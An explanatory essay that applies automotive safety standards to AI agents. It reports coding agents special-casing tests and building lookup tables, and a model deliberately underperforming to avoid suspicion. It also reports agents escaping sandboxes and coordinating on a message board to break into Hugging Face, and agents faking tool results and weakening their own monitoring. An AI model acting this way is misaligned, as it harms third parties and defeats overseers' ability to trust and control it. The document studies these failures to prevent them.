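OpenAI has addressed the opposite problem by testing new models on real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), announced on 16 June, presents the method as an addition to targeted tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) explains that developers take conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, let the new model write the next reply and check the result. They can then estimate the rate of bad behaviour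 before release and compare it with the rate observed afterwards.

The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog post about the research, reports that OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7, and the worst errors were about tenfold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a problem would become more or less common. The Decoder adds that the model does not detect that it is being tested, which is important because some models behave differently when they do.

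OpenAI also checked whether its list of bad behaviours was complete. One new type appeared during the period, when GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. The Daily Pac reports that automated auditing of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is direct evidence that replaying conversations can reveal a hazard nobody had listed, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many others the method would miss.

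Simulation can still miss very rare behaviour. If something happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation with 1.3 million has an 88% chance of containing no example, yet a billion conversations after release would contain about 100. The simulation also replaces only the next reply and keeps everything before it, so the replayed conversations reflect how earlier models behaved. If a new model encouraged users to confide in it more often, the simulation would contain too few of those conversations.

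## Coding agents that game their tests

Developers can train a language model to write code by automatically running tests on its code and basing the reward on the results. The reward may simply be 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to train coding agents, which are models that edit files, run commands and revise their work over many steps. Users want software that works, but the reward depends only on the tests, and an agent can sometimes pass them with software that does not work.

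### A function that rejects the number 7

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can complete. They had a language model alter tests from two established benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. In their simplest example, an agent must write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test requires the function to reject 7. The instructions give the written specification priority, so the agent should report the bad test and stop. An agent that cheats passes the test by adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7, which Zhong and colleagues call special-casing.

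In a harder version, one test requires a function to return 4 for some input and another requires 5 for the same input. Some agents passed both tests by counting how often the function had run and changing its answer accordingly. Others returned an object that the computer treats as equal to everything.

ISO's causal chain fits the prime-number example well. The intended function is a correct prime checker. The insufficiency of specification is a training reward that counts only passing tests. The triggering condition is a test that the agent cannot pass honestly, because the test is wrong or the task is too hard. The hazardous behaviour is presenting the special case as finished work, which causes harm only if someone relies on the function, for example in software that controls a machine. Engineers can create the triggering condition on purpose, so testing in known scenarios (Clause 10)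 works much as it does for a car.

However, the agent receives no reward during such a test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, explains that cheating in an evaluation is evidence of what the model learned to do for reward in training. The evaluation shows that an insufficiency exists, but engineers have to look for it in the training tasks.

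### Rates on different tasks

The table shows how much the results vary with the task.

| Source | Agent | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 (early version) | HCAST, mostly software tasks | Cheated in 0.7% of runs |
| METR | o3 (early version) | RE-Bench, AI research tasks | Over 43 times as often, so roughly 30% or more |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one test result altered | 76% |
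| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, o3 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 54%, 50%, 49% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one test result altered | 2.9% |
| *SpecBench* | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 30 large programs | Hidden-test score 43 to 48 points below visible-test score |

SWE-bench consists of repairs to real software with many files, while LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained problems.

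Putze and colleagues' stages help explain the differences. Zhong and colleagues made every task a triggering condition, so they measured only *P*(*B* | *T*), the probability of the behaviour once the trigger is present. METR's figure for HCAST also depends on how often the trigger occurs. If 1 in 200 of a company's tasks contained contradictory tests, a 54% cheating rate on those tasks would mean cheating on 0.27% of all tasks. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the agent could read the whole scoring function, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

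METR probably missed some cases. It compared two detection methods on the same set of runs from another model. One method found four cheating runs and the other three, with two in common. If the methods miss runs independently, the best estimate is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cheating runs, one more than they found together. The sample is far too small for a reliable estimate, but neither method alone found all the known cheating runs.

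*SpecBench* gives coding agents visible tests of individual features and uses hidden tests to check whether those features work together. For example, a database may pass visible tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, then fail a hidden test that does both. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Most of the gaps between visible and hidden scores had causes like this, and deliberate exploits were rare. A program with a large gap may simply be unfinished, which is closer to a performance insufficiency than to cheating. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far passing tests can overstate quality, but not of dishonesty.

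In the most extreme exploit, the agent built a lookup table instead of a working compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program around the agent compared only visible scores, so it kept the lookup table. Selecting by a flawed score can therefore produce a bad result without any further training of the model.

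*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reviews evidence that several 2026 models still cheat. In June 2026, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Evaluators who check only for unusually high scores would miss this kind of cheating.

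### The case for better tests and clearer instructions

Much of this looks like an ordinary engineering problem. Someone can correct a wrong test, or tell an agent what to do about one. Zhong and colleagues provide good evidence for this view. The table shows GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop and explain if a test is flawed | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
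| Give similarly strict instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Let the agent hand the task to a person | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The option to hand over a task also reduced o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing but worsened performance on honest tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that decline. It worked best for Claude models, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it could not prevent special-casing.

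METR had less success with instructions. On one task it tried four additions to the prompt, with 20 runs each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. When asked whether one such plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR test in which an Anthropic agent used a loophole despite an instruction not to use workarounds.

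These results may differ because Zhong and colleagues gave the agent an acceptable way to stop, while an agent told not to cheat still has a task it may be unable to finish. Handing the task to a person resembles one of ISO's Clause 8 modifications, in which the car asks its driver to take over. Such a handover depends on someone being available to respond.

Better tests also have mixed effects. *SpecBench* added visible tests that combined several features. For a database, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9. For a C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent could not satisfy so many demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, it hardly changed. More tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the right signal.

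The case for simple fixes is therefore strong when engineers know the loophole and the agent's misconduct stays within the task. Three findings from reinforcement learning raise doubts about whether the misconduct stays within the task, and about how engineers would check this.

### When cheating on tests spreads to other behaviour

ISO's chain connects an insufficiency to particular hazardous behaviours. A driving planner with too small a penalty for changing lanes may change lanes too often, but this would not lead it to tamper with the car's crash records. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a much wider effect in a language model.

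They first taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat, using synthetic documents like those in the blind audit. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to exit the test program early with a code that signals success. The reward depended only on passing the tests, but once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of unrelated misconduct. It cooperated with malicious users, and half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, included reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

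Ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks. Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The last remedy, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. One explanation is that a model told that cheating is acceptable does not learn to break rules in general. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculated models can still generalise in undesirable ways.

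Learning to cheat does not always lead to wider misconduct. In a later experiment, two open models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, without documents that described the tricks in advance. They cheated often, but their scores on the same kinds of misconduct tests stayed close to zero. The documents may have linked cheating with bad character in the Anthropic model, or the models may differ in other ways. Engineers who find a loophole should therefore test for wider misconduct, but should not assume they will find it.

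Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training can make a trait more common when the reward does not measure it. Let *s* be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which one update changes the answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait, *T*, then changes by

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

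This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance is positive if training favours answers that happen to have the trait. Suppose 10% of a model's answers cheat, and 30% of these also mislead the user, compared with 2% of the other answers. In total, 4.8% of answers are misleading. If an update doubles the share of cheating answers to 20%, the share of misleading answers rises to 7.6%, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is misleading.

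Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong. The reward depended only on correctness. Their estimates from the equation closely matched the measured change in how often a wrong suggestion swayed the model. But the equation is true by definition, and calculating ω requires the updated model, so the match mainly shows that the sampling was accurate.

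The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to forecast how common a behaviour will become, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning starts and a constant fitted on a single run. The forecast depends on how common the behaviour is at the start and how many standard deviations its reward lies above the reward for the alternatives. This reward advantage determines how fast the behaviour's log-odds rise. For a misbehaviour to go from 1% of answers to 50%, for example, its log-odds must rise by 4.6, which takes 460 steps at 0.01 per step, or 230 if the advantage is twice as large. The method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. It would be a useful addition to Clause 7, although someone must first identify and measure the misbehaviour.

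An agent can also cause harm that its reward neither encourages nor discourages. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) trained models on ordinary coding problems with a background story in the system prompt. In one story, a rival team's new model threatened to make a developer's achievements worthless, and the model being trained wrote a normal solution that also deleted the rival's file. With only background information of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful in 74.4% of training runs, compared with 3% to 28% for three reasoning models. The researchers wrote the stories to provoke such behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it would happen in normal training. Knox and colleagues' check for missing attributes would have shown that the reward had no term for damage to other files.

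### Working for the grader

An agent that has cheated on many different tests might learn a collection of tricks. It might also learn, more generally, to work out what the automated grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking, and define it by how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

Ordinary tests cannot reveal reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained them on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. If *R* is the share of programs with single quotation marks, the measure is

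$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where copy 1 believes that the grader prefers single quotation marks and copy 2 believes that users do. A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader. The opposing preference is essential. Without it, a model might adopt the grader's style simply because it infers that users would like it too.

The team applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training, so none of them was the model OpenAI released. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The versions' choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

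A more worrying result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Broke the promise in 40% of runs | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by 68 in the late version. A developer who tested the late version with the second belief might have thought it more honest than the early one.

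Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents did not mention the tricks these models had learned, so the models had probably learned something more general.

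The evidence that reward-seeking increases during normal training still comes from a single run, that of o3. On 4 December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported no such increase in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. Reinforcement learning can apparently increase reward-seeking, but it does not always do so, and nobody yet knows which features of the o3 run were responsible.

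### Why more varied training may not help

Under ISO 21448, wider coverage should make a system safer by reducing the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3). The equivalent for a coding agent would be training on more kinds of task, so that a trick that works on one kind fails on the others.

This should help against narrow tricks, but finding out what the grader rewards works on every kind of task. A model that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward, so training puts no pressure on it to drop the strategy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

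A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can learn either a separate habit for each kind of task or one general strategy of trying to satisfy the grader. At the start, the general strategy is a million times less likely than each habit. Each of 10,000 updates adds 0.0015 to the log weight of any habit or strategy that works on that task. With one kind of task, both gain 15, so the habit remains a million times more likely. With 20 equally common kinds, the general strategy still gains 15, but each habit gains only 0.75. The difference of 14.25 exceeds ln 1,000,000 (about 13.8), so the general strategy becomes more likely than any one habit.

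*Physics of RL*, a blog post, reaches a similar result with its own toy model, in which enough variety in tasks can make up for almost any initial rarity of a strategy that works on all of them. These are predictions from simple models. Honest work also succeeds on every kind of task, so variety should favour it if graders reliably reward it. Variety favours reward-seeking when different graders make different mistakes, because a model that predicts each mistake gets more reward than one that ignores them. Developers therefore need to check the accuracy of new graders before they add more tasks.

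### When a model recognises a test

Validation relies on a system behaving the same way in tests as it will in use. A car may be driven on different roads after release, but its braking software does not normally behave differently because it is being tested. A language model can do so if its prompt contains clues that it is in a test.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning of this kind had increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models. It also said that models' awareness of being evaluated had already affected alignment test results. Højmark and colleagues saw this problem when they stated the grader's and the users' preferences directly in a prompt. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and followed the users. Another model made the right choice in following the users, but did so because it expected graders to reward that choice, which was the motive the researchers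 were trying to detect.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 5% of cases otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 1%, while the rate in real use is close to 5%. Running more of the same tests will only make the 1% estimate more precise.

Test recognition also weakens the evidence from event-free testing. After 3,000 tests without misconduct, the 95% upper bound on the misconduct rate is normally about 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 80% of the tests, only 600 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises to about 1 in 200. Engineers must know how many tests the model recognised to calculate that bound, and they may not be able to tell from its written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus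 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

More realistic tests help, but only partly. OpenAI's replayed conversations are hard to distinguish from real use because they come from it. Changing a model's beliefs through training, as with the two copies of o3, avoids an obvious clue in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will keep working, since more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

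### Repairs that carry over to new situations

METR warns that penalising detected cheating during training rewards whatever cheating the detector misses. Language-model monitors in Zhong and colleagues' study caught 86% to 89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench. Even if a monitor catches 65%, the other 35% still earns full reward, and training can make it more common. METR prefers to use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them in the scoring program, which keeps the monitor useful as an independent check.

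Closing a loophole does not remove what the model has already learned from it, so developers also train models to behave better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared ways of doing this on older Claude models. Training on situations like those in a misconduct test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better. Misconduct on the test fell almost to zero, even though the test put the AI itself in the dilemma. Training on documents that explained Anthropic's principles and the reasons for them also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

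The first result has a parallel in automotive testing. A car maker could train its software on the exact signs used in a braking test and still have a car that brakes wrongly for other signs. Engineers who retest a language model after such a repair must therefore use tests that differ from the training examples. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the model has changed its general behaviour or learned to recognise the test.

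In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward good conduct in realistic situations. The trained models improved on dozens of measures of alignment, including in fields the training did not cover, and the gains persisted when people or programs tried to provoke bad behaviour. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning teaches only tricks or reward-seeking, and it suggests that varied training can help when the reward is for good conduct.

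But a reward-seeker could show similar gains if it learned that graders reward good conduct and recognised that the benchmarks were graded. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could apply the method used on o3 to models before and after this training. If the trained model became dishonest when it believed the grader rewards dishonesty, its good scores would be weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody is grading it.

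## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and the limits of an operating domain

When a coding agent cheats on a test, the damage usually stays in the code. But in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models tried to pass a cybersecurity test by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. An analysis under ISO 21448 starts from a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for. These agents left their ODD through their own actions, so it is unclear how much an ODD can limit them.

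### A test that ended in an intrusion

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit the vulnerability to retrieve a secret string called the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was responsible for a smaller part.

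The table combines that account with the longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
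| 4–6 July | Agents overload the shared service, and OpenAI takes it offline and repairs it |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume; agents build a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and tells the public |

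Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with public models or datasets. The company had detected the intrusion itself and did not yet know whose model was responsible.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that this model made errors and might have given a misleading picture because it had taken part in the incident.

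### The score the agents expected

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Many did not simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a flag would count only if they had used the intended vulnerability. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and looked for ways to fool it.

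Wijk and colleagues found that the attack grew out of this effort. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its classification, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but both accounts describe an attempt to cheat.

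OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. The agents could have submitted the flag on the first day for full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. This was a flaw in the scorer, but it did not cause the intrusion, because agents that knew about it would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. The agents believed the scorer was stricter and were trying to deceive it, so the obvious repair of making it stricter would only have given them the scorer they expected.

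Impossible tasks contributed more. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. The agents had no rewarded way to report that a task was impossible and stop, and OpenAI now wants to provide one in training.

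### How much the training reward explains

OpenAI calls reward hacking a primary driver of the incident and traces it to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Eric Wallace, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, as saying that for almost every worrying behaviour in the evaluation, his team found a related behaviour in training that might have contributed.

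In the terms of ISO 21448, the insufficiency of specification was that training rewarded results even when agents obtained them by forbidden means. The triggering condition was an impossible task combined with a shared service through which agents could find each other. The hazardous behaviour was leaving the sandbox. Nobody was physically injured, so the result would not count as harm under the standard.

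The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. A behaviour that earned reward in training became more common and then appeared in the evaluation, as one would expect if the reward caused it. Retraining the model without those rewards and repeating the evaluation would be a stronger test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not study training, so their findings neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's explanation.

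The setting also mattered. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Training may have created the tendency, but the way OpenAI ran the evaluation allowed it to appear.

Some security experts denied that the agents had gone wrong. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, who said the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren’t just*, a post written before OpenAI's August reports, objects that ExploitGym's public instructions name the target and rule out unrelated methods. Wijk and colleagues later confirmed that the agents' instructions limited them to the intended vulnerability, and found agents acknowledging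 in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope.

Part of this dispute comes from treating the instructions and the reward as one specification. The instructions prohibited the intrusion, but training had rewarded similar behaviour. The incident therefore probably shows a specification failure in the reward, but it does not show one in the instructions.

Hugging Face's first statement gave no motive for the intrusion. In *Learning to Cheat*, a security company's blog post, Doyhenard (2026) quotes Hugging Face as later calling it an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Doyhenard agrees, and considers reward hacking a better explanation than any individual security flaw.

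### An operating domain for a coding agent

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, proposed in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that developers define an operational design domain (ODD) for an AI system and its components, as car engineers do for a vehicle. She argues that a general model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess its risk until someone states the conditions of use.

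Suppose a company wants an agent to repair bugs in its billing software. Its ODD might look like this.

| Condition | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Bugs that a test can reproduce | The agent returns the task to a person |
| Files | A copy of one program | The computer refuses access to anything else |
| Network | None; staff install the necessary packages beforehand | The connection fails and security staff receive an alert |
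| Other agents | None; each task gets a new machine that shares nothing | Staff stop both agents |
| Time | Two hours | A timer outside the machine shuts it down |
| Release | A person reviews every change | The change waits |

The components need limits too. If a reviewer can properly check 20 changes a day and the agent submits 200, the reviewer is outside the conditions the company designed the review for, even though the agent is still within its own limits. Similarly, OpenAI's shared software service was there to supply packages, and OpenAI had not planned for thousands of agents searching it for weaknesses.

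Once the domain is written down, engineers can look for hazards inside it without also having to consider the agent booking travel or giving medical advice. For example, a bug report may come with a wrong test, and the agent may change the billing program to pass it. The company could add a rule that the agent must question any test that contradicts the written requirements.

Some conditions are hard to check in advance. The company would like to exclude impossible tasks, but it often cannot tell which ones they are. If 2% of 5,000 tasks a year are impossible, the agent will work outside its domain 100 times a year. A time limit can help, much as Conrad and Schildbach's temperature limit helps to exclude slippery roads. An agent that has worked for two hours on a small bug may well have been given an impossible task.

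### When the agent can move the boundary

Call the set of situations in the domain *D*, and let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the situation that follows when the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The agent can't leave the domain by its own actions if

$$T(s,a)\in D\quad\text{for every } s\in D\text{ and every permitted action } a$$

A car does not fully satisfy this condition either, because it can drive off a highway. But engineers know roughly what steering and braking do, and a car does not build new roads to reach its destination. OpenAI permitted agents to fetch software packages without knowing everything the permission made possible. The agents used it in unexpected ways and reached the internet and each other, both of which were outside the intended conditions.

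A small gap becomes dangerous when agents make many attempts. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of opening a way out, and 20,000 agents take 500 actions each. Those 10 million actions will open ten ways out on average, and the chance that they open none is less than 1 in 20,000. Agents that have learned to search for a way out will probably find one sooner.

One agent's actions can also become a triggering condition for another. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. Some refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access. Testing a single agent in an empty sandbox would not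 have revealed any of this.

Restricting tools and permissions can restore much of the operating domain if something outside the agent enforces the limits. The company's coding agent doesn't need a live package service if staff install the packages first, and it can't leave messages for other agents if nothing survives from one task to the next. But each restriction removes useful abilities. Without web search, for example, an agent will fail at some repairs it could otherwise make.

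Permissions also limit an agent's actions much better than its statements. A company can restrict a customer-service agent to refunds of at most $50 each and to the current customer's records, but these permissions do not stop it from telling a customer that a faulty heater is safe to use. The company can also narrow the topics the agent discusses, but customers will still describe unexpected problems, and the agent has to recognise when one is outside its domain.

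Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, compared ways of containing an agent by running 100,000 simulations for each set of controls. In their model, an outside incident requires five events: the agent tries to cheat, escapes, gains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and avoids detection.

| Strong controls | Runs that ended in an outside incident |
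|---|---|
| None | 2.50% |
| Network isolation | 1.87% |
| Monitoring | 1.09% |
| Isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation | 0.30% |

The percentages depend on assumed inputs, so they are not estimates of real risk. The full set of controls still had the lowest rate in all 300 repetitions with altered coefficients, but the model's design favours that result because each control lowers the probability of at least one necessary event and the model multiplies the probabilities. Monitoring does better than isolation partly because it affects two of the five events instead of one. The model also treats runs as independent, which leaves out the message board, where one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. The simulation is a reasonable argument against relying on isolation alone, but it probably understates the danger of letting agents share a service.

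### Can a general-purpose system be safe?

Roel Dobbe, who studies AI from the perspective of system safety, argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that safe general-purpose AI is an oxymoron. In system safety, the tradition that produced STPA, safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around it, in a particular setting. On this view, a developer can't show that a general-purpose model is safe because its setting is left open, just as a steelmaker can't show that steel is safe without knowing whether it will become a bridge or a knife.

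Specialists in safety assurance object to many safety cases for frontier AI on similar grounds. In older industries, a safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. Sketches of safety cases for AI often argue instead that a model lacks some dangerous ability, or that its developers would catch it misbehaving, and include little about where and how people will use it. Mylius's analysis of one such sketch, for instance, identified causes in the surrounding organisation.

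Car suppliers have a partial answer to Dobbe. Conrad and Schildbach analysed a planner without knowing which car it would go into, by stating assumptions that a car maker would later have to check. An AI developer could state that its model is suitable for repairing code when it has no network access and a human reviews its work. The company using the model would then have to show that its own system meets those conditions. This makes a general-purpose model usable as a component of a safe system, which is a weaker claim than calling the model safe.

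The hundredfold difference between OpenAI's evaluation and its customer setup supports Dobbe's view that safety depends on the setting. But the July agents had a narrow task, a named target and a list of forbidden methods, and these did not confine them to the setting their task required. An ODD for a capable agent has to cover everything the agent can reach, including services its task does not require.

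A safety case must also change when new evidence arrives. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and a safety case written in April could honestly have cited those tests. Messages that a team saw in late May contradicted the assumption that agents worked separately. If someone had been responsible for maintaining such a case, they should have reopened it then, six weeks before the intrusion.

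### Field reports and their delays

AI companies have begun to publish reports that serve much the same purpose as field monitoring under ISO 21448. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most occurred in May or June. In one June case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

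On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which in effect narrowed their ODD.

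One of Anthropic's cases took two months to come to light. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam but called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

Such delays make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose incidents happen at a constant rate and take three months to surface on average, with the delays following an exponential distribution. The share that is known after *t* months is

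$$1-e^{-t/3}$$

Only 28% of incidents are known after one month, compared with 74% after four months. A count in mid-October would therefore contain about 2.6 times as many cases from mid-June as from mid-September, even if incidents were equally frequent at both times. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after July, so a real improvement is plausible, but the dates of the 19 cases are weak evidence for it. The count also doesn't give a rate, because a rate requires the number of tasks the agents carried out.

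Companies also depend on records that their agents may be able to alter. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records, but a company would need to keep at least one log beyond its agents' reach to determine whether they had altered the others. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), ABC News reports two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

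The alert of 27 June was genuine and came two weeks before the intrusion, but OpenAI's staff investigated it and let the run continue. Better detection would therefore not have been enough in July. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
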